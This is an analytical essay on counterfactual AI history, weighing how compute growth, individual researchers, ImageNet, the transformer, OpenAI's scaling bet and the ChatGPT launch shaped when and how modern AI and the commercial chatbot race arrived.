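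Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had the opposite experience. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Legg expected computers doing 10^18 calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022, yet his date for human-level AI still looks reasonable. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his more recent estimate. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial general intelligence that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do.

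Cotra's forecast was the most detailed. She estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, and then how fast the AI industry's *effective compute* would grow. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she expected growth of about 3.6 times a year, while the actual figure was about 10.7 times. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year and not the 30% or so she had assumed. Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly what her model had to cross, the difference is large:

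- at 3.6 times a year: 12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years
- at 10.7 times a year: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got that seriously wrong too. If so, the corrected date could sound right partly by luck.

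Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about the date, while Legg may turn out to have been right about the date but wrong about the hardware. Compute and the arrival of AI are therefore connected, but only loosely. Someone who followed the trend could reasonably have expected advanced AI in the first half of this century, but not in any particular decade.

### How soon was GPT-4 possible?

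Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for GPT-4 was available around 2020, two years before the model was trained in 2022. They base this estimate on the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, but don't show a calculation.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 calculations. An Nvidia A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, can do about 10^21 useful calculations in 100 days, so training GPT-4 in that time would take about 20,000 of them. At $10,000 each, they would cost $200 million, or about 3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. In 2019, the same job would have needed about 50,000 older chips costing $500 million, or about a sixth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. When enough computing became available therefore depends on how much of the world's supply one buyer could get, and someone willing to pay enough could have started before 2020.

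The two-year gap shows that companies no longer leave large amounts of compute unused for long. It is weaker evidence that AI arrives as soon as the hardware allows, because OpenAI chose GPT-4's size to suit the chips it could get, and any model sized that way will appear soon after the compute for it does. The gap also excludes the years researchers spent finding an algorithm that could use the chips well.

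The answer is very different for AlexNet, the network that set off the current boom in 2012. Its training took about 5 × 10^17 calculations. In 1997 the US government had a supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons that could do about 10^12 calculations a second. Even at a third of full speed, it could have trained AlexNet in under three weeks. So enough computing power existed 15 years earlier, but only in a machine that no AI researcher could have borrowed to train a network. The collection of labelled images that AlexNet learned from also didn't exist until 2009.

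### Compute against algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithmic improvements made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That gain seems to have come from a long series of discoveries, any of which researchers could have missed.

To find out where the efficiency gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved little compute. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that many language systems used before 2017.

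They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to about 10^22 calculations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, Hoffmann's advice about size and data added a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else added a 2.6-fold gain. The three gains multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two that depend on scale, the transformer and Hoffmann's advice, account for 88% of the total.

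That last step requires a lot of trust in the curves, because it extends them by about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI's post *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The earlier estimate also treated changes in the slope as negligible. The post's author, giving a personal view rather than Epoch AI's, thinks better data explains much of the remaining progress. The author's best guess is that software improves efficiency tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

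In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data by training small models with every combination of model design and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold expected if the gains multiplied. But Patel and Han think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

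The dependence on scale could make compute even more important than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a simple model of an extreme case. Call T the training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Then

capability = min(A, T) × T

Raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 when T is 10, but increases it from 1,000 to 10,000 when T is 100. Researchers with little compute might therefore never notice that such an algorithm was good. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for different ones.

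The training compute of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year, so a 352-fold increase takes a little over four years. By this rough estimate, more compute could have made up for the lack of the transformer, but a typical notable language model might not have reached its 2023 level until around 2027 or later. The delay could have been much longer if the weaker results had discouraged investors.

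### Ideas that suit the available chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) doubts that cheaper compute is enough to make the best ideas win. A research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network, and had used it to train networks to recognise images. But a network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, and ordinary processors handled this badly because they carried out instructions one at a time and fetched data through a narrow channel. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them to pay for better versions. Meanwhile, the most popular AI programming languages, LISP and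 Prolog, suited programs made of logical rules.

The solution came from video games. A game has to calculate the colour of a vast number of dots on a screen many times a second, so engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to do many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers found that neural networks needed the same ability. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

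The cat experiment is also evidence that GPUs weren't strictly necessary. A company as rich as Google could already train large networks without them, though a university group usually couldn't. Without gamers buying GPUs, neural networks would probably have taken off some years later, and in large companies first. Weather forecasting and film-making also need fast parallel calculation, so someone would probably have built similar chips eventually, but for a much smaller market.

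Hooker is more worried about the ideas that may be losing out now. Chip makers design for methods that are already commercially successful, which makes those methods cheaper and the alternatives relatively more expensive, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. Her example is capsule networks, a design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it instead of writing one word after another. This example is weaker because many text diffusion models are transformers and run on the same chips.

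The transformer may also have beaten the LSTM partly because it suits GPUs. It can process all the words of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to go through them in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle. But the transformer still came out well ahead when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by number of calculations rather than training time, so suitable chips weren't the only reason it won. Nobody can make the same comparison for a design that hasn't been tried at scale, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

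### If Nvidia had failed

Nvidia nearly went bankrupt in the 1990s. Its first chip drew objects from curved surfaces, but Microsoft's software for Windows games used triangles, and the chip sold badly. Nvidia also had a contract to make a chip for a Sega games console. Its co-founder Jensen Huang realised that the design was wrong, told Sega to find another supplier, and asked to be paid anyway. Sega agreed and put about $5 million into the company. Huang later said this was enough to keep Nvidia running for six months. It laid off most of its staff and released a successful triangle-based chip, the RIVA 128, in 1997.

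Nvidia's survival thus depended on one generous decision, but GPUs would have existed without it, because rivals such as 3dfx and ATI were selling graphics chips to the same gamers. Nvidia's most distinctive contribution to AI was CUDA, software released in 2007 that made GPUs much easier to use for calculations other than graphics. But Hooker cites researchers who had run neural networks on GPUs as early as 2004, and ATI was working on software similar to CUDA. Without Nvidia, AI might have arrived a few years later and made a different company rich, but there is little reason to think it would have worked very differently.

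### Moore's law as a target

All of this happened while chips were improving at a steady rate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Companies worked hard to keep Moore's law true, though people often treat it like a law of nature. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied missile guidance, argued that trends like this are partly self-fulfilling, because engineers who expect their rivals to keep up the pace will try to do the same. From the 1990s the industry also published roadmaps of what future chips should achieve and when, so that the makers of machines, chemicals and chips could all aim for the same dates.

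Coordination can't fully explain why computing got cheaper. Kurzweil traced the falling cost of calculation back to the mechanical devices of around 1900, long before anyone had a roadmap. Setting a target also couldn't overcome physical limits. Processor clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, although every chip maker wanted faster processors, and the industry turned to doing more calculations in parallel.

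Still, a small change in the pace of Moore's law would have made a large difference to when AI arrived. At one doubling every two years, the 50 years from 1970 to 2020 contain 25 doublings. At one every three years, the same progress takes 75 years and ends in 2045. Bigger budgets could have made up some of the delay, since spending ten times as much is worth a little over three doublings, or about ten years at the slower pace. A slower Moore's law could have delayed AI far more than the loss of Nvidia would have. The form AI took depended more on which calculations the chips did well and how much text people had put online.

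## Would AI's key methods have been found without the people who found them?

Fast chips don't help AI without methods that can use them, and each of the main methods came from a small number of people. Nobody can rerun the field without them, but economists have studied the similar question of what happens to a country or a branch of science when an important person in it dies unexpectedly.

### When leaders and scientists die

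In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident after the Second World War. They left out assassinations because an economic crisis can provoke one, whereas a heart attack comes at a more or less random time. For each leader, they compared the country's average economic growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after.

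Growth goes up and down for many reasons, so they checked whether the changes around these deaths were larger than normal for the same countries. The variance of the changes, a measure of how widely they spread, was 31% larger than ordinary ups and downs would produce. Call the ratio of the two variances J, the number of years T, and the usual year-to-year spread of growth σ, which was about 6 percentage points. The effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is then

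effect = σ × √((J − 1) / T) = 6 × √(0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

if a leader's quality has no connection with the successor's. Growth didn't rise or fall on average, because some successors were better and others worse.

The effect was larger in autocracies, at about 2.1 points, and strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, though with only 22 democratic leaders they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their result fits Sterelny's idea that command-and-control institutions are a source of contingency. A laboratory whose director controls the budget is such an institution, although science as a whole is not.

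Scientists' deaths are more directly relevant. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57, with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who survived. After the deaths, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, but no larger when that scientist had good connections to the main funding agency. This suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas and not just an influential contact.

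Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared 3,076 subfields in which one of 452 star scientists had died with about 31,000 similar subfields in which the star had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though this could be noise. Much of the new work came from outsiders, who drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. The stars hadn't usually blocked them by controlling grants or journals.

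So a field can continue, and even change direction, after its star scientist dies. But half of these scientists died at 61 or older, when they had already published many of their discoveries, so their deaths don't show whether anyone else would have made those discoveries. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI research now depends on large teams at a few companies. A better test for AI is to ask who else had each method, or was close to it, before it became famous.

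### Backpropagation

To improve a neural network, a programmer needs to know how a small change in each of its weights would affect its error. Testing the weights one at a time would take a million runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, finding the effects of all million weights with about as much computation as a few runs.

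Cai and Yuan (2020), in *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, report that several researchers derived the basics of backpropagation in the early 1960s in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as aircraft. *Who invented backpropagation?*, a dated list of contributions, includes Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 program, Paul Werbos's 1981 application to neural networks, and related work from 1985 by David Parker and by Yann LeCun. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method popular, though Hinton says he didn't invent it.

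Without those three authors, then, the method would still have existed, and somebody would probably have popularised it within about three years.

People can also miss an available idea for years. In the early 1960s Bernard Widrow of Stanford spent years trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. His artificial neurons were either fully on or fully off, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect, and he couldn't tell which way to adjust it. Smooth neurons and the control theorists' method would have solved his problem. Even after Rumelhart explained backpropagation to Hinton in 1982, Hinton argued that it wouldn't work well and spent the next few years on a different method.

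An earlier start might not have achieved much. According to the website Serious Science, computers in the 1980s were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s, and researchers could not try backpropagation on fairly cheap machines until then.

### Image recognition and the pictures it needed

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The right label was not among its top five guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the next team. But Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained the same general kind of network on graphics processors. In 2011 their network won a contest for recognising traffic signs, with fewer errors than the human participants.

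If AlexNet's three makers had chosen other careers, the method would have been available anyway. They did persuade computer vision researchers, many of whom had ignored neural networks, by beating them in the field's hardest contest. Another team could have done this a year or two later, since the contest ran every year and chips kept getting cheaper.

The contest itself is harder to replace. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007. Most researchers were trying to improve algorithms at the time, and some colleagues advised her against the project. Her team hired tens of thousands of people over the internet to label millions of pictures. The contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories, while the best-known rival contest had 20 categories and roughly 11,000 training pictures. A large network trained on so few pictures tends to memorise them.

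No known rival was close to finishing a public collection on this scale. This is what we would expect under the Poisson model of discovery if *m*, the average number of people who would make the discovery, were small. Internet companies had plenty of photographs and could have labelled them, but they had less reason to give them away. A delay of two to five years for image recognition seems plausible.

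Neural networks had also succeeded at speech recognition, where by 2012 Microsoft, Google and IBM were all using them to reduce errors. These results weren't fully independent, because Hinton's students had helped bring the method to these companies. Still, neural networks probably wouldn't have stayed unpopular for long, even without a large set of labelled pictures.

### The transformer

A person reading "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" has to connect "it" with the trophy. *Attention* lets a network do something similar by calculating how relevant every other word is to the current one. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network that processed words in order. The transformer, which eight researchers mostly at Google published in June 2017, kept attention but no longer processed words in order.

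Other people were trying to remove the same bottleneck. A month earlier, researchers at Facebook had published a translation network that also processed all the words of a training text at once. It combined attention with convolution, the pattern-matching method used in image recognition, and beat Google's earlier translation system. Without the transformer, researchers would probably have built on designs like this one.

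The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) goes further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thinks that even the older networks that process text in order would probably have worked for large language models, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with the LSTM implies that growth in compute would have needed about four years to make up for losing the transformer. That estimate is probably too long, because researchers without the transformer would have kept improving on the LSTM.

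Later designs give some idea of what researchers might have found without the transformer. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao presented in 2023, keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia trained Mamba-style models and a transformer on the same data, each with 8 billion weights. The Mamba-style models matched the transformer on many tests but were worse at tasks such as copying details from earlier in the text. A hybrid with a few attention layers did better than the transformer on average.

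These designs are imperfect evidence, since their inventors had a strong transformer to learn from and compete with. But they do show that other designs can also work at a fairly large scale. My best estimate from such evidence is a delay of one to three years for a design about as good as the transformer, not necessarily the transformer itself.

 

### The bet on scale

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had much the same design. Gwern asked why Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, hadn't built it first. They had the chips, the money and the people. By his figures, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program.

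Gwern thought the richer labs didn't scale up simple networks because they didn't believe it would work. He thought Google Brain was too focused on practical products, and that DeepMind expected to need the right algorithm for each part of intelligence and planned to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain piece by piece. OpenAI had less money but more people who thought simple networks would become intelligent if they were large enough. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the ideas already existed and that what was missing, besides data and compute, was conviction.

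If that is right, this step depended on individuals more than the others did. Many people could derive backpropagation with a pencil, but only someone who controls a large budget can decide to spend millions of dollars on one training run. Who is in charge matters more when few people can overrule that person, as with Jones and Olken's autocrats.

But Gwern was judging these laboratories from outside, and he underestimated how fast they would change their minds. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, before the end of 2020. Researchers outside OpenAI also had the idea of scaling. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had shown that networks improve predictably with more data and larger size.

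Other companies' models were growing too. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion weights in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, so the size of the largest model outside OpenAI doubled in about six months. Reaching GPT-3's 175 billion would take another 3.4 doublings. At the same pace, another company would have got there around October 2021, about a year and a half after OpenAI. At one doubling a year, it would have taken until the middle of 2023, a delay of three years. However, Nvidia and Microsoft had both seen GPT-2, so even this trend was partly due to OpenAI.

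### Reasoning by trial and error

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published their own versions, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, within days of each other.

Their basic recipe was simple. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek trained a model this way without giving it worked examples of such reasoning to copy, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. Both companies reported that they didn't need the more complicated search methods that many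 researchers had expected.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are a good example of multiple discovery relative to each other, but neither worked independently of OpenAI. Both knew that o1 existed, that it used reinforcement learning, and that it did better when it had longer to think. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a model that it had trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which is better evidence that others would have found the method without OpenAI. Without o1, a similar model would probably have appeared within 6 to 18 months.

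### Copying is easier than discovering

The four months between o1 and its Chinese counterparts show how long it takes to copy a success, not how long it would have taken to discover the method without one. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that scientists are about halfway to solving a problem once they know it has an answer. Wiener's example was the atomic bomb. He thought its most valuable secret was that it could be built, which the United States revealed by using it.

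Suppose four other laboratories could copy a method in four months, but none has started on it. If each has a 10% chance per year of trying it unprompted, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

and the average wait is about three years. If each has a 50% chance, the average wait is about one year. In both cases, once a leader shows that the method works, the others catch up in four months. The observed lag is the same although the delay without the leader would be very different.

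A demonstration also helps followers in other ways. Managers become willing to pay for the work, employees change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and a follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this last thing. If so, DeepSeek's progress was less independent than it looked.

The same caution applies to the gap between today's leading laboratories and those behind them. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights were about three months behind the best models overall, and soon afterwards that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average. If the leading laboratory closed tomorrow, these lags would be a fair guide to how soon others would reach its current level, because the others already know that level is possible. They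 are a much weaker guide to how soon anyone would discover the next new method.

The lag can also make a leader look more important than it is. A follower may be behind only because it has fewer chips, and without the leader, some of the leader's researchers and chips would have been elsewhere. The most trustworthy evidence is therefore work that others did before the famous success, such as Cireșan's traffic signs or DeepSeek's early mathematics model.

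### How long the delays might have been

Adding up the delays for each method would probably overstate the total delay. Losing three years in the 1980s would have mattered little, because neural networks lacked enough data and compute for more than 20 years afterward. Later delays would have mattered more, because less of that waiting time remained. If ImageNet, the transformer, the bet on scale and trained reasoning had all come late, one after another, the ranges below would add up to between 4.5 and 12.5 years. The true total would probably be nearer the lower figure, since compute would have kept getting cheaper and made each missing method easier to find.

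| Method | Who else had it or was close | Plausible delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, popular from 1986 | Control theorists, Linnainmaa, Werbos, Parker, LeCun | None for the method | Publication dates |
| | | Up to 3 years for its popularity | Judgment |
| Image recognition on graphics processors, 2012 | Cireșan and colleagues | None for the method | Contest dates |
| | | 1–2 years for its wide adoption | Judgment |
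| ImageNet, 2009 | No known rival on the same scale | 2–5 years | Judgment |
| Transformer, 2017 | Facebook's network with convolution and attention | 1–3 years | Judgment |
| Very large language models, 2020 | Baidu, Nvidia, Microsoft | 1–3 years | Judgment, helped by the trend in model size |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | 6–18 months | Judgment, helped by DeepSeek's earlier work |

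## Would the commercial AI race have begun without OpenAI and ChatGPT?

By the autumn of 2022, several companies could build a chatbot that held a decent conversation, but none had attracted much public interest. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within four months Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu had all launched competing chatbots. The question of whether the race depended on OpenAI covers two scenarios. In the first, OpenAI exists but doesn't release ChatGPT that winter. In the second, nobody founds OpenAI, so there is also no GPT-3, no early bet on scale by the company, and no group of employees who leave it to start Anthropic.

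### Three companies with the same worry

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe their existence partly to people who feared AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when very few investors would fund research on human-level AI. Their early backers included Peter Thiel, whom they approached through a conference on the future of AI, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. Elon Musk also invested, and later said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

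In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023) describes a 2015 meeting at the Rosewood, a Silicon Valley hotel, where the two men and a group of AI researchers discussed a laboratory that would give its work away. They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

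Altman's belief that AI was inevitable helped create OpenAI, one of the companies that built it. Google's lead also mattered, and Google had that lead partly because it had bought DeepMind, a company funded by investors who were worried about AI.

Donations didn't cover the cost of large experiments. In 2017 Musk and the other founders discussed setting up a for-profit company but couldn't agree on who would control it, and Musk left the board in early 2018. That December he said OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless its work and resources changed dramatically. A few months later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

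Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and about how far those leaders could be trusted. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Most of the money in the next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. If the exchange had failed a year earlier, Anthropic might have had far less computing power in 2022.

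The three laboratories therefore weren't independent of each other. Anthropic in particular can't count as a company that would have started the race without OpenAI. Google is the best candidate, since its Google Brain laboratory dates from 2011 and published the transformer without OpenAI's help.

### What the court decided

The public has Altman's email because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. He lost in May 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk wanted Altman removed, OpenAI's restructuring undone, and damages, which The Free Press Journal puts at $150 billion and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals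 $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) puts at $134 billion.

The jurors decided the case on the time limits, so they never had to say whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk announced an appeal but hadn't yet filed one, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis. He first asked the judge to make this part of the case final, and she hadn't done so. In the rest of the case, which continues, Musk and his company xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals, and OpenAI has made claims against them. The judge has expressed doubt about Musk's remaining claims because competition in AI is so fierce. In July she appointed a retired federal judge to mediate, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports.

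The court record is better evidence of people's motives than of what would have happened without those people. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, but that argument also served their case. The old emails are more trustworthy because the people who wrote them didn't know who would win, although lawyers chose which ones to present.

### Two weeks' notice

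OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early the next year. In mid-November, its executives decided to release a chatbot based on an older model first. Futurism, drawing on a New York Times report, says employees had two weeks to prepare. The Times reported that the executives feared another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and that they also wanted feedback from users. ChatGPT started the race, but OpenAI released it partly because it already expected competition.

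OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team called it a "low-key research preview", and that Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, remembered that it couldn't do arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that none of them had been "that enamored by it". Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* that staff saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology.

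Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million in January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). The reaction surprised specialists more than the technology did. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, from the first week, praised the chatbot's writing as more coherent and detailed but found that it had the weaknesses of earlier language models.

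If people who had used the system for months underestimated demand by a factor of ten, executives at other companies were unlikely to have judged it much better. The industry learned how many people wanted a chatbot from ChatGPT, which OpenAI almost didn't release, so the date the race began looks quite accidental.

### What the rivals had

| Company | What it had in November 2022 | Who could use it |
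|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, a conversational model announced in 2021 | Some members of the public, in a very restricted test |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback | Researchers and paid testers |
| Anthropic | Claude, a general assistant | Selected testers |
| Meta | Galactica, a model for scientific writing | Everyone, for three days |
| Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters | Everyone, from September |

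Google had been in the best position. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas wanted the company to release their chatbot, but managers worried about safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and started Character.AI. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it didn't want to set off a race.

Meta released a language model called Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT. It was supposed to help scientists, but users quickly got it to write confident nonsense that looked like research, and Meta took the public demo down after three days. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI had presented it as an experiment for the general public, and it refused many requests that would have embarrassed the company.

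Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 and sped up work on AI products, as Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* describes. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot the next day. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Claude and GPT-4 both came out on 14 March, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later. In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

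The speed of these launches shows that the rivals already had most of what they needed, but not that they were about to use it.

### The case that someone else would have started it

Investors were already putting large sums into generative AI before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022 they valued Jasper, which sold a writing tool built on GPT-3, at $1.5 billion, and Stability AI, the company behind a popular image generator, at about $1 billion. That month, Microsoft was also discussing a further investment in OpenAI and building GPT-4 into Bing.

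Costs were falling too. In September 2022 OpenAI cut the price of its largest GPT-3 model by two-thirds, from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). A chatbot that was too expensive to give away in 2021 could have been affordable in 2023 even if it were no better. Cheaper models would also have let smaller companies try products that Google considered too risky.

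So the race had several potential starters, and only one had to succeed. But many of them depended on OpenAI, including Jasper and Bing, which used its models. These examples are therefore strong evidence that the race would have started without ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that it would have started without OpenAI.

### The case that it could have waited

Google had more to lose than a startup. It earned about $162 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts, and a false answer from Google makes headlines. At a staff meeting that December, Google's leaders said the company had to be more careful than a small one because of the risk to its reputation.

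Suppose a successful chatbot would gain a company G, and an unsuccessful one would cost it L. If *p* is the chance of success, launching is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

Suppose success is worth $20 billion to either company, while failure would cost a startup $1 billion and Google $10 billion. The startup should launch if it thinks the chance of success is above about 5%, but Google should launch only if it thinks the chance is above 33%. If both think it is 10%, the startup launches and Google waits. If the startup's product then becomes a hit, Google may raise its estimate to 50% and launch as well, even if the technology hasn't changed.

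The figures are made up, but the model explains why a company with a working chatbot could hold it back for over a year and then rush it out in weeks. Once a rival had launched, waiting also became risky, since users might leave Google for good. Two or three cautious companies could each have kept waiting for another to take the risk of launching first.

Character.AI released a public chatbot more than two months before ChatGPT, and neither Google nor Microsoft panicked. Perhaps an entertainment product didn't show them how valuable a chatbot was, or perhaps it needed another year to grow. Either way, releasing a chatbot to the public wasn't enough to start the race. Some company had to show a large audience that a chatbot was useful for nearly everything.

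By 2026 the market was clearly large. The Information (2026) reported in the summer that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is valued at $852 billion and that Microsoft has invested more than $100 billion in it since 2019. Microsoft had directly committed only about $13 billion by 2023, so the larger figure probably includes data centres and other costs.

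With demand on this scale, companies would have been unlikely to overlook chatbots for decades. Even without consumer chatbots, they would probably have learned from software development alone that language models were worth a great deal. Anthropic never had a consumer product as popular as ChatGPT, but in August 2025 it reported annualised revenue of over $5 billion, much of it from selling models to programmers and other businesses.

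Spending is weaker evidence than revenue, because companies spend partly to keep up with each other. If five firms each build a data centre because the other four are building one, their total spending is little evidence of what any of them would have done alone. The revenue also can't show when the race would have begun, since nobody had seen it in 2022.

### Did research on human feedback speed up the race?

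OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method safety researchers developed to train models on people's judgements. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, people who worried about AI may have helped start the race, which is a serious criticism of that kind of safety research.

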